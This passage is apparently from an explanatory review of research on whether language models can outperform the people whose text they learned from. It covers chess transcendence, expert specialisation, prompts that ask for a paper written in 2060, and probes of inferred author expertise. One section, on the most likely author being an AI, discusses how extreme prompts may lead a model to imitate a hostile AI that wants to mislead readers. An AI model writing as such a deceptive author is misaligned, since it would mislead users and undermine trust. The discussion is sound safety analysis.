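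This explanation is plausible, but three networks are not much evidence for it. The comparison of moves covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. A network of this size may also be unable to play above a rating of around 1,500 without seeing the board, which would produce the same results. The ratings are indirect, since the networks played only Stockfish, whose own ratings came from games against other programs.

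Chess models may also infer the players' strength from the earlier moves, which would restrict the vote to players of similar strength. A model continuing a game between beginners would then copy the errors that beginners share, even at a low temperature.

Lower temperatures also improved the scores of several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. The passages contain the information needed to answer, so the result does not show that a model can supply facts it lacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

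### When specialists write more than others

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work from chess moves to facts. It took the structure of a database of real facts and gave everything in it a fictional name, so that no existing model could know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these things, and GPT-2, a small language model, learned from the paragraphs.

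In one test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. After training on 100 such experts, the model was right more than 80% of the time when it always chose the most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions, so a vote among everyone may fail. Specialisation can help if the people who know a subject also write most of the text about it. In the example with three mistaken speakers, suppose the speaker who knows the answer writes five times as many replies as each of the others. The truth then has a probability of 5.7% and the misconception 3.8%, so the most probable answer is right again.

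A model can outperform the people it learned from without a low temperature. Suppose a chemist is right about chemistry 90% of the time and about law 10% of the time, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each is right half the time across both subjects. If each writes 95% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from its ordinary probabilities will be right 86% of the time on each subject (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Zhang and colleagues excluded this case by assuming that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

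For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that beating both in this way requires

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

Here r is each expert's expected reward on question x, g is the share of the text about x that the expert writes, and E is the average over questions. So on average, the expert who is better on a question must also write more about it.

To test this, they divided their facts into 5,000 areas and varied how much the experts kept to what they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts. Accuracy improved as the experts wrote less outside their own areas.

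Cunningham's model implies that an imitator will do worse when people write outside their expertise. If two people write down guesses about everything, including what the other knows better, the imitator should learn something like the average of their beliefs, and so do worse on each person's own subject than that person would. He thinks language models work as well as they do because people mostly write about what they know. On some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the people who write most may be the least accurate. In October 2023 he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, and it listed them as if they were facts.

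### Answers that no single writer had

Interpolation, the third of Cunningham's mechanisms, combines information from different people to get an answer that none of them had, whereas a vote or a specialist can only supply an answer that somebody already has. In his example, there are three unknown numbers, u, v and w. One person has observed u + v + w and u − v + w, and can work out v from the difference. Another has observed u + v + w and u + v − w, and can work out w the same way. Neither can work out u − v − w, but if both write down what they observed, a model can find it by subtracting 2v and 2w from u + v + w. For instance, if the first person observed 8 and 4 and the second observed 8 and 6, then v is 2, w is 1 and the answer is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

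This is derivable knowledge, and real language models derive it much less reliably than the arithmetic suggests. Abreu and colleagues tested this with two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain book was born. Different experts knew the two facts, and no expert knew both. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the separate facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know.

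The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered 34% of the two-step questions that needed two experts correctly, compared with the 20% that simple shortcuts would have achieved. Adding varied wordings of the separate facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues explain that naming the intermediate fact turns the problem into two questions, each of which somebody in the training text could answer.

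The model had both facts here, and the difficulty was in combining them. Asking for the steps helps with this too, and the steps show which facts the model combined, so the user can check each one.

### Skills that people cannot explain

People can often recognise things they cannot produce or describe, such as a persuasive text. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge. If a model learns to predict people's judgments accurately, its parameters contain some of what those judgments depend on. A program can then use the model's predictions to search for the text that people would rate highest. People cannot do this search directly, because they can only judge a text after somebody has written it.

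Cunningham's main example is a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human ones 70% of the time. He is cautious about this result because it is unclear whether the people who wrote the summaries were trying to meet the criteria the raters used. Training on ratings goes beyond predicting existing text, so the example applies more to post-trained assistants than to base models.

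Learning people's tacit judgments helps a model only if those judgments are right. For example, a model that has learned what doctors find convincing can write a convincing diagnosis, but the diagnosis will be no more accurate than the doctors' sense of what is convincing.

### Asking where Venus will be

The last mechanism is that a model might find a pattern that people have missed in the same records, because models and people have different priors. A prior, in Cunningham's sense, is an expectation about what the world is like, and it determines what someone concludes from limited data. In a similar case from the 1950s, researchers found that simple statistical formulas could beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few pieces of information.

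Cunningham imagines a language model whose training text includes many observations of the sky, which contain a regularity that no astronomer has recognised. He compares two prompts, "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". An answer to the first would come from someone who uses the accepted theory, so a good predictor should repeat that theory's errors. The second is an unfinished report from someone who has looked at the sky, so a model that has found the regularity should complete it with the true position.

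In the second prompt, the speaker has information that the model lacks, just as the doctor had the ammonia result. But here, earlier observations may determine where Venus will be, so the model can work out the answer if it has found the pattern.

The Venus example is hypothetical, and Cunningham did not know of a clear case in which a language model had outperformed people because of better priors. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the Venus example. They trained a network on simulated orbits of planets that followed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough. Instead it predicted the forces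 poorly, and the formulas that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the data.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network started training with no indication that neighbouring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples to stop small errors from building up. Their network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

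The result supports Cunningham's view that priors matter, since the network's design determined which account of the orbits it learned. But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they were looking for when they chose these changes. Nobody would know in advance which design would work for an undiscovered pattern. The networks also learned from exact simulated positions, while a language model would have to extract its observations from text that people wrote for many purposes.

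A model can complete the sentence about Venus correctly without having the right explanation, because Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where the planet will be. Answering a question about the force the sun exerts on Venus requires Newton's law, so a model that predicts the planet's position correctly may still get the force wrong.

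## Theory: prompting for a speaker who knows more than anyone in the training text

Cunningham's second Venus prompt works by changing the kind of document. A user could try to take this further by describing a document that only a writer who knows more than anyone in the training text could have written, such as a research paper from 2060.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and four other AI safety researchers, is the fullest statement of this idea. They want to get useful research out of a powerful model by having it predict what human researchers would write under favourable conditions. Much of the paper is about what could go wrong.

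### What a prompt can establish

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events into training text. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and split it into tokens. The model can predict only what can pass through this procedure, so it cannot predict the melting point that the chemist has told nobody.

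A prompt acts as one more observation from this camera. The model infers which states of the world would probably have produced it, then predicts what else the camera would show in such a world. The same prompt can lead to different worlds, depending on what information the model already contains. Suppose the prompt is a report that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead.

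Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, rather than a condition on a fact. A user can give the model a camera image of a diamond in a vault, but cannot stipulate that the diamond is there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the camera. (Getting a model to reveal what it has inferred about the diamond is a separate problem, called Eliciting Latent Knowledge.) Similarly, a prompt that begins "The following proof is correct" establishes only that somebody wrote those words, and people also write them above incorrect proofs.

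They tried this on a post-trained version of GPT-3.5, using the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution. When the heading also included "ARC Technical Report", after a research group in the field, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The response could have been the model's best attempt at a solution, or just its prediction of how a report claiming success would read. The added words did not seem to have the same effect on the base model.

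### A research paper from 2060

Suppose a user who wants to read the chemistry of 2060 gives a base model, trained on text up to 2026, the heading "Melting points of organic compounds from structure alone. Received 14 March 2060." A good predictor has to weigh every way such a heading could have been collected as training text. The invented numbers below show how many documents with a heading like this the model might expect to find in that text.

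| Explanation | Expected documents |
|---|---|
| A story or game set in 2060 | 40 |
| An AI system's reply to a similar request | 24 |
| A present-day chemist's serious forecast | 15 |
| A joke or parody | 10 |
| An ordinary paper with the wrong date, such as 2060 for 2006 | 10 |
| A real paper from 2060 | 1 |

Perhaps 1,000 real papers will have headings like this one in 2060. The model has seen no text from after 2026, so it may give only a one in 1,000 chance that its camera covers 2060. If so, it expects 1,000 × 0.001, or one such paper. If it expects 100 documents with such headings in all, the probability that this one is a real paper from 2060, as the user wants, is 1%.

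More detail in the prompt can help. Suppose the developers tagged every training document with its date and web address, and the user adds a tag with a chemistry journal's address. If only one in 100 of the stories, AI replies, forecasts and jokes would have such an address, their total falls from 89 to 0.89, and the real paper's probability rises to about 8%. But papers with the wrong date also appear at journal addresses, and their probability rises to 84%, so the model would most likely write an ordinary old paper under the wrong date.

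Training the model to assign a high probability to the camera covering later years would make a bigger difference. If the model assigned a 50% chance to the camera covering 2060, the expected number of real papers would be 500, and the real paper would have a probability of about 83% even without the journal's address.

Even then, the model would write only its best guess at such a paper. The real paper would rest on decades of experiments that nobody has run yet. Their results are unavailable knowledge, so the model would have to make them up, and by Gao's argument it would report them as confidently as someone who had measured them. The heading could still bring out derivable knowledge, such as a rule that follows from published data but that no chemist has noticed.

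Hubinger and colleagues consider fiction a minor problem, because a user can supply more observations. The title of a definitive textbook might come from an April Fools' post, but this is less likely if the prompt also contains technical reviews, news reports and signed endorsements from researchers. However, they warn that a very unlikely set of observations may look like a prompt that somebody wrote for a language model, in which case the most likely continuation could be more of the prompt.

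Some prompts explicitly ask for fiction, such as one in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) for a film script set the day after a possible event. In the script, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, whose models are described in the prompt as never wrong, discuss whether the event happened. A scriptwriter working before the event doesn't know the outcome but can make the characters certain of anything, so their certainty isn't evidence about the event. The prompt may still change how the model uses what it knows.

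### Whether models write from a later date

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models mostly did not predict the future. When asked for a text from a later year, GPT-3.5 tended to write like someone in the present and used "today" to mean the present. They also asked a version of the model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

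Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They measured a model's "current year" by asking the model for it, and also by giving the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2040 there", and checking whether it preferred a past verb or a present or future one. In 13 base models, the year at which the preference changed was within about ten months of the end of the training data on average.

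They then told a small post-trained model that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. It named that year correctly in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verbs changed tense at the right year in only 1.7%. When told that it was 2058, it gave that year but still favored present and future verbs for years from 2030 on. The best of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, named every year correctly and changed tense correctly in 53.3% of cases.

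These results show that a model can state a new date without writing consistently from that date. They fit the guess that a model given a prompt dated 2060 mostly writes as a present-day author would. But the test covers only verb tense, and a model might keep a strong grammatical habit even if it otherwise reasons well about 2060.

Hubinger and colleagues propose, as one remedy, training a model on text in order of date, so that it always has to predict text later than any it has seen. They point out that most of the gaps would be short, so a model that has learned to predict tomorrow's news may not be able to predict research decades ahead. *Time-R1* (2025) did something similar on a small scale, using rewards to train a model whose knowledge ended in 2023 to predict when later events would happen. The training used 7,000 news articles from January to July 2024 and synthetic data for the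 following seven months, so it extended just over a year past the end of the model's knowledge.

Their other remedy is the tags with dates and addresses. A tag is also only an observation and can be wrong, so they suggest that developers commit to using only genuine tags in training. This takes work for older text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained models on Polish text from before 1918, notes that a printed source's date is a claim in its catalogue data that somebody has to check.

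### When the most likely author is an AI

A user can leave out the date and ask for work of exceptional quality, which makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a program.

An AI author might know more than any person, as the user wanted. But the model might predict an AI that wants to mislead its readers, and so write what that AI would write. This imitation could do harm even if the model were less capable than the AI it imitated.

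Hubinger and colleagues' argument sets a limit on how unlikely a prompt can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a one in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would fake whatever text the user asks for. If people had a one in 100 chance of producing that text, then once it appears, the probability that the AI wrote it is about 1%. If their chance was one in a million, the probability rises to 99%. This assumes that the AI knows what the user will ask for and can fake it perfectly, which Hubinger and colleagues admit is not fully true.

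The paper discusses several ways to make the predicted author more likely to be a human than an AI. A prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or one in which some researchers have survived a nuclear war and carried on working. The predicted researchers only have to find an answer, since people in the real world can put it into practice. But a disaster does not rule out an AI that existed before it, and a prompt that describes an unlikely disaster gets closer to the limit.

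Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns not to expect any in the text it predicts. The filter would have to catch all of it, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. Another proposal is to split a problem into parts and have the model predict a short period of work on each. The user could not feed the results of one prediction into the next, because a year of research appearing overnight would itself be unlikely. If each prediction independently had a 1% chance of producing a hostile AI's text, this would happen on average once in every 100 predictions.

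Another option is to train only on text from before AI systems wrote much, though this leaves out recent knowledge. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes several projects that trained models on text from before a given date. One of them, TiMaGPT, is a set of twelve small English models with cutoff years between 2011 and 2022.

Alternatively, a model trained on all available text could write as if from the past, although its training data would cover later events. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models do this. Kimi K3, a recent model, had a date error of 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for the post-trained version of Talkie-1930, which was trained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text. The older Qwen2.5 72B had an error of 84.2 years. Strong models can therefore place their writing in the past fairly well, but their training data includes much text from the past and none from 2060.

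### How far above human level

The most cautious proposal, from Hubinger and colleagues, is to ask the model for less capability. They think careful prompts might reach what they call "max human", roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They write that prompting for anything beyond that practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI. They suggest trying a series of less and less likely prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve, since asking for more than the model can do adds risk without benefit.

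They argue that predicting a single researcher could bring modest gains. People do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so a model that predicted a researcher who was always rested and in a good mood could be more productive than the real researcher. A prompt could also describe the start of a project and ask for the results a year later.

The researchers in such a prediction would learn more than the training text states by working longer on what it contains. That work can produce knowledge that can be derived from the text, but writing "one year later" in the prompt does not give the model a year's worth of computation. Having the model write out its reasoning gives it more computation, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be necessary. However, they note that a person would divide a problem into steps that suit people, while other steps might suit the model better.

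Rubi Hudson, one of the five researchers behind the proposal, looked back on it about a year later in *the case for predictive models*. The proposal had received mostly positive reactions but little discussion, and most of the group had moved on to other work. Hudson mentions the objection that a model that predicts the real world may be unable to predict hypothetical ones without more training. This objection matters for the imagined disasters and undisturbed research groups, but not for every use of a predictive model.

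A commenter on *the case for predictive models* questioned whether asking for less is safer. The commenter argued that if careful prompts get less out of a model than other methods do, users would have to wait for a larger, more dangerous model to get the same help. Hudson largely agreed about present models but expected developers to build the larger ones anyway. Another commenter still saw the prediction of deceptive AI systems as a major problem. The exchange was about safety and did not settle how much better than human work the output could be.

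### Asking for success can select luck

A user could also specify the outcome, for example by asking for a paper whose predictions later proved correct. Research on decision-making shows a problem with this. A decision transformer is a network trained on records of past behaviour, each labeled with the reward that followed. When a user asks for a high reward, the network chooses the actions that went with high rewards in the records.

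Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a gambling game. The recorded players choose each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but never pays exactly 1. Of the records with a reward of 1, two-thirds show the safe action and one-third the gamble. A network asked for a reward of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average reward will be

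⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would not help, because the records of success leave out the gambles that failed.

Ortega and colleagues explain this as a form of the self-delusion in the box game. Suppose the recorded players did not know where the prize was and chose boxes at random. In every record where a player opened box 1 and got a prize, the prize was in box 1. If a user asks for a game that ends with a prize and the model opens box 1, the model will infer that the prize must be there, even though the user's request had no effect on where the prize was.

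The same happens with the compound whose melting point could be any of ten values. Suppose a user adds the sentence "This estimate later proved exactly right." The sentence fits all ten values equally well, so each keeps its probability of 10%. But a careful chemist who gave a range from 141 to 150 °C would not have been exactly right, so the estimate is now more likely to have come from a chemist who named a single value, and the reply becomes more confident but no more accurate.

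Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, such a network can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a player reached it gives no information about the player's luck. They therefore group the records by how the players behaved, so that a record's group gives no information about luck, and label each record with its group's average reward. In the gambling game, this raised the best average reward from −0.02 to 1.0, the maximum. On the same scale, it rose from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

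Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in decision transformers because a user can ask for a particular level of reward instead of the highest possible. They also warn that a user can easily ask for a reward far above any in the records.

The closest equivalent to Paster and colleagues' remedy for a language model would be to ask for a method with a good record rather than for a correct result. This should help when the model can carry out the method, as with a calculation from published tables. But if the method is to melt a sample three times and average the readings, the model can only invent the readings.

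## Experiments on whether models infer how much an author knows

A prompt that describes an expert, or sounds like one, can help only if the model connects features of a text with how much its author knows. People often make similar judgments about strangers, so the model's accuracy can be compared with theirs.

### How well people judge each other

Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, recruited 100 people online. Each person chose two subjects as strong points, such as basketball or classic rock, and got two more at random. In every subject, these informants answered 30 multiple-choice questions and described 12 pictures, typically in about seven words each. Another 160 people, the evaluators, then read pairs of informants' descriptions of the same pictures and picked the informant they expected to have scored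 higher on the questions.

The evaluators were right 65% of the time with one description from each informant and 74% of the time with twelve. The latter is close to the practical limit, since even someone who knew which informant had done better on half of the questions could predict who would do better on the other half only 79% of the time.

The most useful cue was specific detail, meaning names and facts that the picture did not show. Informants who scored above 90% on the questions gave an average of 1.68 such details per description, and those who scored below 50% gave 0.55. But details can be wrong. One informant correctly identified Stephen King in a photograph but called him the writer of *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote.

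Evaluators who knew less about a subject gave informants more credit for such errors. In the equation that Bower and colleagues fitted to the choices, each true detail raised the odds of choosing an informant by about 38%. A false detail raised the odds by about 15% if the evaluator had scored 50% in the subject, but had no effect if the evaluator had scored 90%. Ignoring false details was right, because they had almost no connection with how much an informant knew.

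Counting details worked for the less knowledgeable evaluators because only 14% of the details were false. It would work less well on text where invented details are common, and Bower and colleagues mention AI-written answers as an example.

### Author types in a toy encyclopedia

In Andreas's toy world, a simple classifier called a probe identified with 98% accuracy whether an author believed one set of propositions, another set or both. If the two sets were the same size and didn't overlap, that is about the best any reader could do. An author who believes both sets would then pick five propositions in a row from the same set one time in sixteen, and until she picks one from the other set, a reader can't tell whether she believes both sets or only one.

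The network also used this information when it wrote. When Andreas started it from the average internal state for documents of the first type, it wrote text of that type 89% of the time and otherwise wrote like an author who believed both sets. Changing a model's internal state to see how its output changes, called steering, can show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. A probe might also pick up information that doesn't affect the output.

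This toy world leaves out most of what makes a real author's knowledge hard to judge. Its authors have fixed beliefs and state one in every sentence. They never hedge, learn anything new or keep quiet about what they know, and their sentences have no tone that could mislead a reader. The network learned which beliefs go together, but it could not have learned which authors were well informed, because neither set of propositions is true.

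Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activity of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. People write reviews to give an opinion, so the opinion is usually clear from the words. An author's knowledge may be harder to infer, because few people write to show how much they know, and some write to hide how little they know.

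### Player strength in chess

In chess, researchers can check a model's estimate of an author's skill against the player's rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games from Lichess. The networks learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time, and that text did not include ratings.

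Karvonen then trained probes on the networks' activations around the thirtieth turn to distinguish players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks with random parameters were right about 70% of the time, so even those networks' activations contain some evidence of skill, and training the network added about 20 percentage points. Leaving out players rated between 1,550 and 2,050 made the task easier. When a probe had to estimate the exact rating, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

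To test whether the networks use this estimate, Karvonen averaged their activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the averages gives a "skill direction". He added this direction to the activations or subtracted it from them while the networks played the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1,300. He repeated the test from positions that followed 20 random moves. The table gives the networks' win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

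| Network and starting position | Skill lowered | No change | Skill raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Smaller, normal start | 5.5% | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 3.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

Random moves look like those of very weak players, and Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games containing them as low-skill. He argues that the network then predicts weak moves although it is capable of better ones, and that strengthening the skill direction recovers part of the lost ability. If so, the network's inference was reasonable but wrong, because no weak player had chosen those moves. A base model may likewise continue a user's clumsy draft less well than it could.

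In games from the normal starting position, steering the networks towards higher skill helped very little. Karvonen points out that the average rating in the training games was 1,690, which is above the networks' own level. The networks' activations could distinguish players rated above 2,050, who were much stronger than the networks. A model can evidently recognise an author's greater skill more easily than it can produce what that author would produce.

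Chess is a favourable case for these experiments because a player's moves show skill directly, whereas a writer can sound like a chemist without knowing any chemistry.

### Bugs as evidence about the programmer

Computer code is closer to chess than to prose, because mistakes in it are evidence of how much its author knows. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on public code, and tested it on prompts with and without subtle bugs. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), larger models wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, even after a buggy prompt, but the gap in performance between clean and buggy prompts grew with model size.

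The explanation in *Inverse Scaling* is that buggy code in the training text tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor will continue a buggy file with more bugs. That is consistent with the model inferring that the programmer is careless. But small models make so many mistakes anyway that a buggy prompt cannot make them much worse, and this alone would make the performance gap between clean and buggy prompts grow with model size.

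A later experiment gives more reason for caution. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models, with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, on completing partly written programs. On one set of problems, the models solved 41.1% to 54.9% at the first attempt when the code they were given was clean, and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug.

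Even a drop this large is not enough to show that the models were imitating a programmer they had judged to be bad. They often wrote the same continuation as they had without the bug. Suppose somebody has changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the first lines of a program that adds up a list of numbers. A model that continues in the usual way will produce a program that doesn't work, without having inferred anything about the programmer. In other cases the bug did change the models' predictions, but they still failed to work around it.

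### Popular errors and truthful authors

A model can also give false answers because it accurately predicts what badly informed people write. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. GPT-3's answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is an example, since many people write this. Its answer of 14,812 for 1,241 times 123 was an ordinary mistake, because nothing in the training text favours that number.

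TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of them. A person with internet access avoided them on 94% of a sample of 250 questions. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked about breaking a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, and only the largest mentioned bad luck.

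Lin and colleagues had chosen many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 model got them wrong, which biases the comparison against it. But they found the same trend in GPT-Neo/J, a model family they had not used to choose questions. The largest model in that family was 17% less truthful than one-sixtieth-size model in the same family. Larger models did better on ordinary questions that had the same sentence structure as the original ones. Both results support the view that larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

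These scores are out of date, since they describe GPT-3 and other models of its time. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite a 2022 follow-up which found that truthfulness rises again once models are large enough. They also warn that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model could improve its score by learning that "no" is often the right answer.

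Joshi and colleagues propose an explanation for how a model can favour true statements when nobody has labeled its training text as true or false. They suggest that truthful authors resemble each other, for example in how formally they write and in which facts they accept. A model could then learn to recognise a "truthful persona", meaning a group of authors who tend to be right. When a question looks like one these authors answer, the model would answer as they would.

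Their first test used Alpaca, a post-trained model. They trained a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only its activations on the question. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than chance. The score rose as the model processed more of the question. Since Alpaca had not yet generated an answer, Joshi and colleagues think the probe was probably picking up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

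They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. According to human judges, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers cut the share to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not help. Because the facts were unrelated, the model must have learned something more general. It may have learned to answer as a truthful author would, or only to be suspicious of the question. On a separate collection of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

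A second experiment shows what the training text must be like for such a persona to form. Joshi and colleagues invented four arithmetic symbols, each with a true and a false meaning. If a symbol truly meant addition, for example, putting it between 3 and 2 would give 5, but an author who wrongly took it for subtraction would write 1. A small network learned to predict equations written by simulated authors, each labeled with a name. Some authors never used the fourth symbol in the training data, so the network had to guess how they would use it.

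When some of the other authors were usually right about every symbol and another was usually wrong about every symbol, the network predicted that an author who had been right so far would be right about the fourth symbol too. But when each author was right about only some of the symbols, and these were mostly different for each author, the network predicted that even the most reliable author would get the fourth symbol wrong, because the most similar author it had seen misunderstood that symbol. So a model can predict that a knowledgeable speaker will be right about something new only if, in its training text, people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others.

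Probes could recover both the true and the false result from the network's activations, whichever author's text it was continuing. The network seems to have computed both and then selected one according to the author. So inferring a truthful author helped it select a meaning it had already learned from other authors. Joshi and colleagues accept that a model could not do this where its training text contains no true statements.

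### What assistants infer about their users

In a conversation with an assistant, the user writes the prompt and the model predicts the assistant's reply. A model can therefore represent how much the user knows separately from how much the assistant knows. Most recent work on inferring expertise concerns the user.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three small post-trained models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). They averaged each model's activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The result, which they call an expertise vector, represents how competent the user seems and comes entirely from what users say about themselves.

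The models used this information in their answers. Fuentes and Mueller asked them work-related questions from 20 occupations and rated the readability of the answers with standard formulas that count long sentences, long words and unfamiliar words. Steering towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and steering away from it made them easier. Fuentes and Mueller did not measure whether the answers also became more accurate. In nearly every occupation, the expertise score was higher when the user's job, as mentioned in the prompt, matched the question than when it did not.

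The same vector affected hiring decisions. The models read 111 résumés for an information technology job, in versions with different names, and answered yes or no. Gemma-2-2B accepted 49.6% of the candidates without steering, 74.6% with steering towards expertise and 24.8% with steering away from it. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 95.3%, 98.9% and 41.2%. But the candidates Llama rejected without steering often had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so its unsteered decisions must have depended on other things.

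The vector may also not be specific to expertise. Fuentes and Mueller built similar vectors for qualities such as leadership, adaptability and teamwork, and most of them pointed in nearly the same direction. The vector for experience was one of the exceptions. The expertise vector may therefore represent a general impression of a good employee that is only loosely related to what the person knows.

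Cues unrelated to competence can also change the score. Fuentes and Mueller added phrases about the user's gender, race or income to the same questions. They report that Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to users who described themselves as low-income, Hispanic or Black. But they also write that the differences by race and gender were not significant, so that evidence is inconsistent. The evidence on income is clearer, since the models' answers to high-income users were harder to read in most occupations. Mentioning a relevant job generally reduced such differences in the answers.

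*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tried to infer expertise from questions that people had written themselves. Forty students typed 1,270 questions to a chatbot about tasks in chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1 then predicted each rating. Given the text of the question and ten of the student's earlier questions and ratings, it was off by 0.49 points on average. Adding data about how the student had typed, such as pauses and corrections, reduced the average error to 0.40.

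Earlier methods that used only text were off by between 1.16 and 1.35 points. But more than half of the ratings were 1, so a program that always guessed "novice" would have been off by 0.95, less than any of them. Much of GPT-4.1's advantage may come from the ten examples, which show how a student usually rates himself. The students also took a short quiz after each task, but Park and colleagues compared the predictions with the students' own ratings, which measure how much the students thought they knew.

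A user who sounds like a novice may still get an expert's answer from an assistant. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's Bing Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of a sample of 25,000 conversations. A base model would be more likely to continue at the level of the text it is given, as Karvonen's networks did after random moves.

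### Knowledge, style and claimed status

Models clearly pick up signs of how much an author knows. In chess, where the signs are hard to fake, models detect something close to actual skill. In ordinary language, the evidence so far mostly concerns style and what people claim about themselves. Joshi and colleagues admit that they do not know which features mark the truthful persona they describe, or whether those features are related to truth.

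Style is still useful evidence, just as specific details were for Bower and colleagues' evaluators. Even a layman who copies a chemist's phrasing into his prompt will benefit, because the model becomes more likely to use the chemistry it has stored.

A test that separated knowledge from style would keep a text's wording the same and change only whether its claims are true. A model could pass this test on facts it has stored, like the evaluators who scored 90% in a subject and gave no credit for false details. The strongest assistants of 2026 should pass it on more subjects than Alpaca or Gemma-2 would, but none of these experiments used them.

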